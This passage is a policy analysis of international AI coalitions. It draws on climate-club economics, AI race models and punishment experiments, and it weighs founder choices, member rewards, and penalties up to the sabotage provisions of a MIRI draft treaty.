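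Signatories may also be unwilling to carry out their threat not to proceed. If nine states had signed and the tenth refused, the nine could still get 5.5 each by waiving the clause. A tenth state that expected them to do so would stay out and get 9. Penalties solve this problem because if each of the nine imposed a penalty of 0.5, the holdout's payoff would fall to 4.5, less than the 6.5 it would get by joining.

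Six small countries without chip factories or large data centres could satisfy a minimum-membership clause that counted only signatures, but they would have no effective penalty to impose. A clause for AI would need to measure members' weight, such as their share of the advanced-chip supply chain or of the market for AI services. The measure should match the penalty, because a state can have a large economy but no control over chips.

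### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus asked whether a modest penalty could overcome the small coalition paradox. Members of his proposed club would keep their domestic carbon price at or above an agreed minimum and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff is meant to make countries join, so it would not depend on how much carbon was emitted in making the goods.

His model divides the world into 15 regions and uses data on output, emissions and trade for 2011. He tested four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 per ton of carbon dioxide, each with 11 tariff rates, from zero to 10 per cent. For each combination, the computer started with a set of members and repeatedly let random groups of regions change sides if every region in the group gained. It stopped when it could find no such group. This is a stricter test than the usual one, in which only one state moves at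 a time.

In Nordhaus's model, no region joined at a zero tariff. When he started the model with a coalition of the countries that had accepted binding limits under Kyoto, and included no penalties, the coalition always fell apart. With tariffs, the results depended on how much the club required of its members.

| Minimum carbon price per ton | Emissions cut if all regions join | Tariff and result |
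|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | Full participation at 2% or more |
| $25 | 18% | Full participation at 2% or more |
| $50 | 36% | Over 90% of the possible gain at 5% or more |
| $100 | 72% | Not all regions join even at 10% |

A more demanding club can achieve less. At medium tariffs, the $100 target produced a lower average carbon price than the $50 target, because most regions preferred to pay the tariff rather than join. Doubling the carbon price more than doubles the cost of membership, while the harm from a given tariff stays the same. With few members, the penalty for staying out was also weaker. An AI coalition that banned frontier training might likewise leave more developers unrestrained than one that required only testing and inspection.

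The gains from membership have to be hard to renegotiate. Nordhaus describes three regions that share a surplus of 300 equally under an agreement that needs only a majority. Two could propose to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and a later majority could overturn that division too. He therefore ruled out payments between members. An AI coalition that let members bargain over shared computing power could face the same instability, which is a reason to fix the shares before states join.

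Even with tariffs, 6 of the 44 combinations had no stable outcome. In one of these, with a $50 price and a 2 per cent tariff, the model kept moving between coalitions that averaged 2.9 members.

These results come from a simulation with favourable assumptions, most importantly that outsiders do not retaliate. Nordhaus would secure this by amending international trade law. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) warned that trade restrictions strong enough to work might lack credibility and legitimacy, and recommended separate but linked agreements on individual gases. *Climate club politics* (Unger, 2026) reviewed 136 publications, compared them with existing clubs, and found no club that followed Nordhaus's design or charged tariffs. Most clubs share knowledge and support policy. The Powering Past Coal Alliance, whose members pledge to phase out coal power, consists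 largely of countries that burned no coal or had nearly stopped when they joined.

### Founders, holdouts and retaliation

Two later models relax some of Nordhaus's assumptions. In *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025) let outsiders retaliate with their own trade taxes. Founding members move first, and other countries then decide whether to join. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour looked for the highest carbon tax that would still bring every country in, and found that it depended heavily on who the founders were. If the European Union and the United States started the club, the highest tax was $53 per ton and global emissions fell by 18.6 per cent. With China as a third founder, the tax rose to $89 and emissions fell by 28 per cent, which is 68 per cent of the reduction that an ideal worldwide tax would achieve. With the European Union as the only founder,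 the club could achieve 33 per cent of that ideal reduction.

They also tested a milder trade policy, in which countries tax imports according to their carbon content but do not require other countries to join a coalition to gain market access. This achieved only 3.4 per cent of the ideal reduction. A foreign firm cannot lower the tax by cleaning up its own factory, because the tax is based on the average for its industry, and goods that are not exported escape it altogether. The same import duties can have very different effects depending on whether a government can avoid them by changing its policy. For AI, this favours penalties that end when a state accepts the rules over permanent surcharges on its products.

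Bourany (2025), in *The Optimal Design of Climate Agreements*, is less optimistic about universal membership. He looked for the combination of carbon tax, tariff and members that would maximise world welfare. The best club had a carbon tax of $110 and a tariff of 50 per cent, and left out several fossil-fuel producers, including Russia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran. If countries could not free ride, the best tax would be $130. Tariffs cannot close this gap because a country can lose no more from them than it gains from trade. Russia and Iran trade relatively little in goods other than fossil fuels and would lose heavily from a carbon tax, so no general tariff would persuade them to join unless the carbon tax is very low.

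But every country joined when Bourany added tariffs on oil and gas exports. A penalty works best if it removes something the outsider cannot easily replace, even if the outsider's economy is otherwise fairly closed. This supports the focus on chips in AI proposals, at least until outsiders can make their own.

When Bourany also let outsiders retaliate together, leaving the club became more attractive if the carbon tax was high and the tariffs moderate. But retaliation also made a trade war more damaging to both sides, and a large enough club could use the threat of escalation to force everyone in. A small coalition has more to fear from such a war than its targets do. Bourany disagrees with Farrokhi and Lashkaripour about universal membership partly because they had different aims. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour lowered the tax until everyone would join, while Bourany allowed the club to keep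 a higher tax and do without some countries.

### Experiments with punishment

All these models assume that governments calculate their interests correctly. Laboratory experiments can show how people make similar choices, although the participants are usually students playing for small stakes.

Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006), in *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*, let 84 people choose between two groups in each of 30 rounds. In both groups, members could pay tokens into a common project, but each earned the most by keeping their own tokens while others paid in. In one group, members could also spend tokens to reward or punish each other, and each token spent on punishment took three from its target. Only about a third of the players chose this group at first. By the end, more than nine in ten belonged to it and contributed almost all their tokens, while contributions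 in the other group had fallen to nearly nothing.

The experiment suggests that people who dislike the idea of punishment may accept it once they see how much better a group with punishment does. It is weaker evidence about penalties on outsiders, because members punished only one another and each group kept the benefits of its own project. Players who stayed in the group without punishment could not benefit from the other group's contributions, as an outsider can benefit from a coalition's restraint, and could not harm its members.

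Punishment can also backfire. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) describes a similar game played in 16 cities, without the choice between groups. In some cities, such as Boston and Copenhagen, players mostly punished people who contributed little, and contributions were high. In others, such as Athens and Muscat, they often punished people who had contributed more than they had, perhaps in revenge for earlier punishment. Contributions there did not rise appreciably, so the tokens spent on punishment were wasted. This behaviour was more common in societies with weaker norms of civic cooperation and less trust in the rule of law. A state that considers a coalition's rules illegitimate might likewise retaliate against the members that penalise it, a possibility that Nordhaus assumed away.

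### Models of AI races

*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (Han and colleagues, 2020) studies penalties and rewards in a race where teams can take safety precautions or skip them to move faster. Teams tend to copy whichever strategy is doing better. When skipping precautions is dangerous for everyone but still benefits each team that does it, punishing unsafe teams by slowing them down can make safety the winning strategy. When the danger is small, the same punishment slows useful innovation and leaves society worse off. Rewards that speed up safe teams avoid this over-regulation in several of the cases studied. A coalition unsure how dangerous the technology is would therefore have a reason to start with rewards, provided they do not also speed up dangerous work.

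Penalties matter most when defection brings a large head start. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers building enforcement of AI rules into the chips themselves, models an agreement between two states or blocs. A side that defects restarts the race with a better chance of winning, but both sides lose the protection from catastrophe that the agreement gave them. Defection pays when

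*w*·*V* > *d*·*L*

where *w* is the rise in the defector's chance of winning, *V* the value of winning, *d* the rise in the risk of catastrophe and *L* the loss from one. Suppose that winning is worth 100 and a catastrophe costs 200. If defection raises the chance of winning by 20 percentage points and the risk by 5, it gains 20 and loses 10. If the agreement limits the head start to 5 points, defection gains only 5 and no longer pays. The most stable agreement, other things being equal, is therefore the one that gives the first defector the smallest advantage. Early detection helps for this reason even without a penalty, since the other side can respond sooner.

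A state's decision to race depends as much on the value of winning as on the chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose to race or pause. If the loser of the race keeps some of the benefits, the risk of a less severe catastrophe is enough to make pausing rational. An agreement that promised every member a share of the gains from AI could therefore reduce the temptation to race. Roussel and colleagues also find that states are more willing to pause when they are unsure whether superintelligence is possible. Support for a pause could therefore weaken as superintelligence comes within reach, unless fear of losing control grows faster.

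Fudenberg and Koh show how two firms could restrain each other without outside help. Both keep pace with safety research, and if either stops doing so, both race indefinitely. In their model, this threat is credible when a firm's best reply to a racing rival is to race too. The threat then sustains restraint if each firm would earn at least as much when both keep pace indefinitely as when both race indefinitely, and if this stays true as the technology advances.

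If a firm responded to a rival's racing by racing too, Nordhaus would call this an internal penalty, because the firm would be playing the same game more harshly. A tariff is an external penalty, because it comes from a separate relationship such as trade. Internal penalties also hurt those who impose them, and in this case the firm would raise its own risk of disaster. Nordhaus argues that internal penalties can hold only a few countries together, since a large group is unlikely to abandon a useful agreement because one small member cheated. Such a threat might be enough between two leading AI companies, but a coalition of 50 states would need a penalty that hurt the offender more than it hurt everyone else.

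Secrecy weakens the threat of retaliation, because a firm that hides a new model can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the danger is low and can sustain restraint when it is high enough, however long the delay before release. When the danger is moderate, restraint survives only if the delay is shorter than a certain limit, so requiring developers to disclose internal models would make a difference only in that range.

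A firm that is ahead faces a harder choice than one that is level with its rival. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader slows down or stops while the follower races to catch up, and they then advance together. The leader gives up its advantage for a safer future, but it refuses if safety research is so far behind that the wait would be too long. It must also believe that the follower will slow down after drawing level. In one example, a leader facing a rival that never slows earns 0.3448 for each unit of its initial profit by racing at once, and 0.3396 if it first lets the rival catch up. The difference is only 1.5 per cent, so a small outside reward for slowing down would reverse the choice.

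### Where the climate analogy fails

Countries that cut their carbon dioxide emissions reduce the damage even if another country refuses to. But if a single reckless AI developer could cause a worldwide catastrophe, restraint by nine states out of ten might achieve almost nothing.

Suppose that in the ten-state example restraint brings a benefit of 10 to each state, but only if all ten take part. No state would then free ride, because a state that leaves gets 0 instead of 6.5, and full membership is stable without any penalty. But the coalition also becomes fragile, because it can no longer survive a mistake or a change of government in one country. If each state had an independent 95 per cent chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all ten did so would be about 60 per cent. Once one member had left, the others would also have no reason to continue. Nordhaus raises a related problem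 for climate change. If emissions above some threshold caused unlimited damage, many different combinations of national cuts would keep the world below it, and a coalition might survive one country's departure but not several countries entering and leaving.

AI may also reward a single winner, whereas a country that keeps burning coal only saves money. In the ten-state coalition, a state would stay if the prize for leaving and racing alone were worth 6.5 or less. Penalties of 0.5 from each of the other nine would raise this limit to 11. But if the prize is the power to dominate everyone else, trade penalties may never be large enough, and the winner might be able to make the others lift them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that racing would bring such dominance. If they are right, ordinary penalties could work, and a coalition might gain more from persuading governments to share this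 doubt than from making its penalties harsher.

Penalties on outsiders to an AI coalition are also likely to cost the countries that impose them more than tariffs would. In Nordhaus's model, small tariffs benefit the countries that impose them, and this is much of their reason to join. In one example, with a carbon price of $25 and a tariff of 4 per cent, the United States gains $44.1 billion a year by joining a club of rich countries, of which $36.7 billion comes from its own tariffs on outsiders. Without that income, joining would still be worth $7.4 billion, because the United States would escape the other members' tariffs. But a country that bans chip exports loses sales and collects no tariff. If enforcing the penalty cost the United States more than $7.4 billion in this example, it would do better to stay out.

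Nordhaus's model also has only one period, long enough for tariffs to influence every government. If an outsider were a few months from building a decisive system, a penalty that took years to weaken its economy would come too late to change its choice.

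## Who would belong, and what members would gain

A coalition can only threaten to withhold what its members have, so the choice of founders largely determines how much pressure it can apply. In the climate simulations, the choice of founders also determined how strict the rules could be before countries refused to join. Proposals for AI differ most on whether the founders need to include the United States, China, both or neither.

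### The states that control the chips

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes a coalition that starts with the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe, because together they can stop others from building frontier AI. He estimates that they account for more than 90 per cent of the chip supply chain's value. Members would regulate frontier AI at home to a common safety standard, share its benefits with states that would otherwise get little, and coordinate export controls so that outsiders could not undercut them. Sharing the benefits is meant to compensate members for the burden of the rules.

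A central organisation would write the standards, and each state would put them into its own law. The organisation's experts and other member states would then check the results. A state that failed to comply could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software. Most states willing to accept these terms could join, and O'Keefe leaves open whether they would have to be democracies.

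Excluding China helps to erode the advantage the plan depends on, and China is already trying to make its own advanced chips. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips it could buy under licence, while it built up its own industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent thought the Chinese were "probably many years behind", though he has reason to say so because he belongs to the government that restricts the chips. If he is right about the orders, China is willing to give up some performance for independence, and an offer of chips would do little to persuade it to join.

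O'Keefe also admits that the plan works best if private companies develop frontier AI and their governments regulate them in good faith. A government that sees AI as a matter of national security may regulate its own leading companies leniently or build the systems itself.

### Democracies first

Amodei would choose founding members by their political systems. He expects AI to become the main source of military and economic power and fears that it could make repression permanent, so he thinks it matters greatly which governments have it. Under his June 2026 plan, members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate safety testing, defend one another against AI attacks, and harmonise rules such as those for drug approval so that new treatments reached all of them sooner. They would also have to renounce AI-powered repression.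 Less closely aligned countries could join once they met the standards, and ideally the whole world would do so.

Amodei's coalition would have much the same founders as O'Keefe's, because the countries that control the chip supply chain outside China are mostly democracies. But a monarchy that hosts large data centres and accepts every safety rule, for example, might be able to join O'Keefe's coalition at once, while it would have to give up AI-driven repression before joining Amodei's.

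That condition is hard to reconcile with restraining a race. The Chinese government could not meet it without changing how it rules, so it would see the coalition as a plan to keep China permanently weaker. Amodei writes that the coalition would help democracies to "contain and outcompete" repressive regimes. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a laggard races because it sees its one chance to overtake, and the prospect of permanent exclusion would make that chance more valuable. Amodei also runs a company that competes with the Chinese developers who would lose access to chips.

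However, a bigger lead would give democracies more room to slow down. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States could pause alone for only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Amodei's plan leaves members to decide whether to use a longer lead to pause or just to go further ahead.

A small version of such a club already exists, without the safety rules. The leaders of the Quad (the United States, India, Australia and Japan) met in Manila on 17 November 2026. President Trump announced an AI accelerator and more than $85 million to expand access to "trusted" AI in the Indo-Pacific, according to The Straits Times' *Trump makes AI push with Quad leaders as China rivalry grows*. He wanted nations with shared values to dominate the technology, but his reported remarks did not mention limits on how they develop it. Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI supply chains,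 has a similar emphasis.

### The United States and China together

Scher and colleagues would have two rivals, the United States and China, govern the agreement as the first members of an Executive Council. The two countries could later add other powerful states. They do most frontier development, but without worldwide enforcement, Scher and colleagues expect the next closest developer to catch up, probably within a couple of years.

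They think other states would follow because the two leaders are influential and because those states would come to understand the danger. Members could receive security as well as access to shared compute, and states that still refused to join could face economic sanctions. A small council could change the rules quickly as the technology changed. Each leader could gather its own evidence of the other's compliance instead of relying entirely on common inspectors.

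The United States would lose its lead under the plan. Scher and colleagues accept that the plan also opens some paths to authoritarian abuse, though they think it opens fewer than the present course does. A council of two would struggle to act against either member. But the most immediate obstacle is that neither government has asked for such an agreement, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not exist.

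### The US–China dialogue in late 2026

The two governments have begun something much more modest. Their negotiators discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month, they agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported. They also agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name does not mean that the talks are about ASI.

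On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control of them. The aim was to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over chips and export controls unresolved. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres.

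Bessent announced afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, or defined a "major" military action.

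Trump's own statements are mixed. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), a report for The Epoch Times, quotes him as saying that he and Xi both want "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but also that "whoever wins SI wins". At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026).

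None of this limits how either country trains its models. Both could keep humans in charge of their weapons and still race to build more powerful systems. But the incident channel could make each side a little more confident about what the other is doing, and a later agreement would need shared testing methods. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Middle powers acting without either

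Another design assumes that neither superpower will cooperate at first. It relies on middle powers, states with some economic or diplomatic weight but no realistic chance of winning a race to ASI. On its own, such a state can do little except ally itself with a superpower and hope that its ally wins, keeps control of the technology and respects its independence afterwards. Together, middle powers could refuse to trade in AI hardware and services with countries that stay out of the coalition, and impose heavier penalties as those countries' research became more dangerous.

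The agreement's minimum-participation clause requires signatories together to hold at least 20 per cent of world GDP and 20 per cent of world population, so early signatories would not have to provoke a superpower before they had much leverage. The designers consider this threshold high enough to put pressure on a superpower but low enough to reach without one. If membership kept growing, each superpower might see that by joining first it could leave its rival alone against everybody else.

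Rich countries would find the population condition harder to meet. On rough figures for 2025, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia produce about 30 per cent of world output but have less than 10 per cent of the world's people. To meet it, they would need India to join, or a group such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. The European Union and India alone would narrowly meet both conditions.

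The members' share of world GDP is a fair guide to how much a superpower's AI companies would lose if members closed their markets, but it doesn't measure the members' control over chips. The population condition seems more useful for showing that the coalition represents more than a few wealthy governments.

Before the threshold is reached, superpowers could threaten to cut off trade or withdraw military protection from states that sign, or offer one important state a better deal. Several of the obvious members depend on the United States for their defence. The designers also concede that a superpower confident of reaching ASI soon might accept complete economic isolation for the chance of total victory. Their plan is therefore most likely to work early, when governments are least likely to think such drastic action necessary.

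### Universal membership

The case for including every country is that a dangerous system could harm people anywhere, and a developer could move to any country outside the rules. The United Nations is the obvious place for universal rules. In August 2025 its General Assembly decided to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments, but neither can make rules that bind states.

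China proposed a different institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). The signatories make up about 15 per cent of the UN's membership and include China, Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos. Of these six, only China has a large part in making advanced chips.

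WAICO shows that a broad organisation can form quickly. But its declared aims are for AI to be beneficial, safe and fair, and a state can endorse these without stopping any AI development. Binding limits would be much harder to agree on. A rule that needs everyone's consent can go no further than the least willing state will accept, and Nordhaus found that a more demanding club could lose so many members that it achieved less. The United States is also as unlikely to trust a body based in Shanghai as China is to trust Amodei's coalition.

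These groups are already competing for the same states. India belongs to the Quad, while Indonesia and Pakistan have signed up to WAICO. All three are among the populous countries a middle-power coalition would most need. They could join more than one group, but each offer from a superpower gives them another reason not to upset it.

### What members would receive

In the ten-state example used earlier, a state gained 2.5 units by leaving a coalition that included everyone. Rewarding each member with 2.5 units would cancel that gain just as well as penalising each outsider by 2.5. But once all ten have joined, nobody has to impose the penalty, whereas somebody has to provide 25 units of rewards in every period. Ten identical members could not provide the rewards by transferring units to one another, since each transfer would make one member better off and another worse off by the same amount.

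A good reward is worth much more to the member that receives it than it costs those who supply it. Access to an existing AI model is an example, because its developer has already paid to train it.

| Reward | Who pays | Can the coalition withdraw it after a breach? | Does it spread frontier capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The buyer, or suppliers if they give a discount | Only future deliveries | Yes, unless somebody controls how the chips are used |
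| Supervised compute | The host country or a common fund | Yes, immediately | Little, if trained models cannot leave the site |
| Shared laboratory | The members that fund it | Access, but not knowledge | Yes, among its members |
| Market access | Local firms that face new competitors | Yes | Indirectly, by raising developers' income |
| Technical aid | The donor | Only future aid | Depends on what it teaches |
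| Share of the profits | Leading developers or their governments | Yes | Only if recipients spend the money on AI |

**Chips** are attractive because the recipient controls them, but that control also makes them hard to take back. If a chip is useful for four years and the coalition expels its owner after one, the owner keeps three quarters of the benefit. O'Keefe mentions mechanisms built into chips that could block certain uses after export, but calls the idea speculative. Denying chips to outsiders also has a cost, much of which falls on chipmakers. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that Nvidia said in its annual report that it was effectively shut out of China's data-centre market by the end of its 2026 financial year, and that its absence had helped competitors build larger networks of customers and developers.

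**Supervised compute** solves much of the problem of withdrawal. Members would run their work in a data centre operated by another member or by the coalition, and the operator could refuse forbidden jobs and disconnect anyone who broke the rules. Without supervision, renting out compute is almost as risky as selling chips, which is presumably why the American rules of November 2026 cover overseas data centres. The drawback is that users would depend on a host that might read their data or cut them off over an unrelated dispute.

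Governments that dislike this dependence may get a better offer elsewhere. Xi has proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, India, Brazil and Russia. A government that ran open-source models on its own computers would not depend on a host. O'Keefe warned in 2024 that his coalition might have to compete with Chinese aid that came with fewer conditions. If it does, it will have to offer members more or ask less of them.

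A **shared laboratory** would let members pool the cost of frontier research and watch one another's scientists up close. It would also create a kind of monopoly. If the coalition expelled a disloyal member, that member's researchers would still know what they had learned there. British scientists worked on the American atomic bomb during the Second World War, and although the United States cut off most of the collaboration in 1946, Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. Scher and colleagues object to building ASI jointly on the more basic ground that nobody yet knows how to make it safe, whoever is in charge.

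**Market access** is the main thing middle powers can offer. A government can open or close its market by law, so this reward is easy to withdraw. But it matters most to countries that sell AI services and very little to a state whose secret project has no customers. Amodei's proposal to harmonise drug approval could appeal to more countries, since patients would benefit as well as exporters, but each country would have to accept more of the others' judgements about which drugs are safe.

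**Technical aid** is already on offer. InfoCom reports that Xi announced 5,000 training and seminar places for developing countries in July 2026. The Quad's $85 million would buy about 2,700 Nvidia H100s at 2025 prices, far fewer than developers use to train a frontier model, so its value will depend on what else it pays for. Helping a hospital use an existing model does little to spread dangerous capability, but teaching engineers to train large models spreads much more, and a donor cannot take that knowledge back. O'Keefe would let recipients choose among subsidised models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity to run them, training and cash.

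A **share of the profits** can compensate a state for staying out of the race without giving it any technology. Roussel and colleagues found that states are readier to pause if the loser keeps some of the benefits, which makes this an important reward. It is also the least credible one, because a country that gained overwhelming power from AI could stop paying, and the countries that had held back could not make it continue. The offer would be more credible if payments began early, or if the leading states put money into a fund that they could not control alone. O'Keefe expects funding to be difficult, as it has long been for arms-control bodies.

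### The precedent of Atoms for Peace

O'Keefe takes his title from President Eisenhower's speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. The United States then led in nuclear technology, and Eisenhower proposed to spread its peaceful uses while limiting the danger of weapons. Countries came to receive reactors, fuel and training in return for promising not to use them for weapons and, increasingly, accepting inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes civilian uses and carries out the inspections.

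Most recipients used the nuclear technology for research, medicine or power and never built a bomb. India is the best-known exception. Canada supplied it with a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States provided the heavy water the reactor needed to run. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but no international inspectors monitored its use. In 1974 India used plutonium from the reactor in a nuclear explosion, which it called peaceful. Canada broke off nuclear cooperation, but India kept the reactor and the knowledge.

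A supplier that withdraws a reward may also give the recipient a reason, or at least an excuse, to make the product itself. The United States supplied Iran with a research reactor, which began operating in Tehran in 1967, but stopped supplying fuel after the 1979 revolution. In 2010, when Iran began enriching uranium to nearly 20 per cent, a large step towards weapons-grade material, it said that it needed fuel for the reactor.

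The Indian case suggests that inspections should begin when the technology arrives and that a vague promise of peaceful use is worth little. It also suggests offering rewards that the supplier continues to control. A coalition that gave a member model weights would be worse off than Canada was, because the member could copy the weights without limit. O'Keefe recognises this danger and wants benefits to be useful to recipients but also "robust to their defection".

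Simply giving members less would be a mistake. O'Keefe notes that some developing countries think nuclear benefit-sharing fell short of what they were promised, and he wants recipients to help design the rewards from the start. AI chips also have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, so controlling them strictly would deny members more benefits.

### Legitimacy and speed

At WAICO's launch, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). If a small coalition governed AI, people everywhere would bear the risks, but only the members' governments would decide how much risk was acceptable. Xi has also complained that unequal access to AI could create new historical injustices, though his government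 also gains if developing countries distrust American coalitions.

A closed group may also miss dangers that arise outside it. Its members can inspect data centres on their own territory and track the chips they export, but they might learn of an accident in an outsider's laboratory only through spies. Even in a country with no frontier developer, someone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. Local officials and researchers would be the most likely to notice, and they have less reason to tell a coalition that excludes their country.

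Advocates of small groups reply that waiting for everyone could mean having no rules when they are needed. Two or even ten governments can agree on terms sooner than 193 can. Scher and colleagues warn that AI could soon speed up its own development and that more countries could start making the necessary hardware, either of which would make an agreement harder to verify. They intend their group to grow, as does Amodei, and O'Keefe would let most states in from the start.

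This is a good argument for letting a few states impose urgent limits on themselves. The argument is weaker when those states write rules for others or divide the benefits, because states that join later must accept what the founders have chosen. Outsiders also cannot be sure that the founders will want to expand. Each new member makes the others safer if the coalition's purpose is restraint, but founders who want to keep an advantage in chips or profits have a reason to refuse new members, who would reduce their share.

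Founders could make their promise to expand more believable by publishing the conditions of entry and admitting any state that meets them, without a further vote. Members could also cooperate with outsiders on some matters. The United States and China agreed to alert each other to serious AI incidents without being in a coalition together, and a small group could offer the same arrangement to every country from its first day.

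## Penalties for staying out or breaking the rules

Rewards alone won't persuade a government to join if it would rather race for ASI than share a data centre, so most proposals also penalise outsiders and members that break the rules. The table lists the main penalties, roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Penalty | What the target loses | Who else pays |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of benefits | Shared compute, aid or profits | Almost nobody |
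| Fines | Money | Almost nobody, if the target pays |
| Exclusion from markets | Customers in member countries | Those customers |
| Denial of chips and cloud services | The means to train and run models | Chipmakers and cloud companies |
| Asset freezes and visa bans | Money held abroad and freedom to travel | Banks, universities and employers |
| Secondary sanctions | Trading partners in other countries | Those partners, who may be allies of the members |
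| Embargo | Nearly all trade | Members' exporters and the target's ordinary citizens |
| Sabotage and force | Data centres, models and possibly lives | People near the site, and many more if fighting spreads |

The order is only approximate. Losing access to chips can hurt an AI developer more than losing its foreign bank accounts, and an embargo that causes shortages of medicine can kill more people than an act of sabotage. The penalties also suit different targets. A fine works on a company with sales or property in a member country, but nobody can collect one from a hostile state. Visa bans and asset freezes apply to individuals, such as officials and researchers. MIRI also proposes that researchers risk arrest for dangerous work even if they move to a country outside the agreement.

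Severe penalties are hard to confine to the target. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran and threatened foreign companies that did business there. The French oil company Total then gave up a large Iranian gas project, although the French government still supported the agreement.

AI services are also hard to withhold from only the intended targets. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, describe how the US Commerce Department told Anthropic in June 2026 that it needed licences to provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. Woodward and Rogoyski advise allied countries to negotiate guarantees of access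 and to keep open-weight models in reserve. If many coalition members kept such models in reserve, they would help to develop the substitutes that an outsider would need.

### The MIRI draft agreement

Article XI of the draft by Scher and colleagues sets out a complaints procedure for members. A state that suspects another member of cheating notifies that member, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the accuser is not satisfied, it can take the matter to the Executive Council. If the council finds a violation, it can impose closer monitoring, make the offender give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the measures in Article XII. Article IX, in a version of the draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also requires members to punish their own researchers and organisations for forbidden work, in proportion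 to the offence.

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders, even those not accused of anything. Outsiders could still rent chips in member countries under the coalition's monitoring, but members could later stop these rentals and also bar outsiders from using AI models online.

Article XII of the draft applies to both members and outsiders once there is credible evidence that a state or company is trying to develop ASI or is about to start. Members should normally first try trade restrictions or other economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The draft then allows "Protective Actions", in which a member may sabotage the project by hacking, seize its chips, or destroy the hardware by military force.

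These actions must be necessary and proportionate, and a member may not use them to take territory or change a government. A member that acts must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. Other members promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council then reviews whether the action was justified. In *Article XII*, the version on the If Anyone Builds It website, the Council also reports to a conference of all the parties.

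The draft does not say how large economic sanctions should be or how long members should wait for them to work, and members may skip them in an emergency. The duty to limit harm to civilians covers only the Protective Actions, although an embargo can also do great harm. The UN embargo on Iraq in the 1990s left civilians short of food and medicine while Saddam Hussein stayed in power. *Banning the Worst Excesses of Economic Coercion* (Millar and Tilahun, 2026) observes that the moral case for sanctions assumes they are more humane than force. Tilahun and Okafor argue in *"Humanizing" Economic Sanctions* that the governments that most often use sanctions dislike any comparison with war, which keeps the humanitarian rules of warfare out of the debate.

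A more serious flaw is that the draft makes it easier to attack a site than to inspect it. A challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so either the United States or China could block one. But a single member may take Protective Actions based on its own reading of the evidence, and the council reviews them only afterwards. A member that could not get an inspection approved might therefore be tempted to attack the site instead.

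A member that wants to leave the agreement must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its chipmaking equipment. It remains liable to Protective Actions after it leaves. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China each permanently shut down the other's clusters. These measures make leaving less attractive, but they also make joining riskier for a state that doubts the coalition will last.

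### Penalties fixed in advance

The middle-power agreement starts by restricting trade in AI with outside countries. If an outside country's research became more dangerous, members would tighten export controls, then sanction particular people and organisations, then impose a broad embargo, and finally cut the country off from their economies altogether. In extreme cases they would treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to defend themselves.

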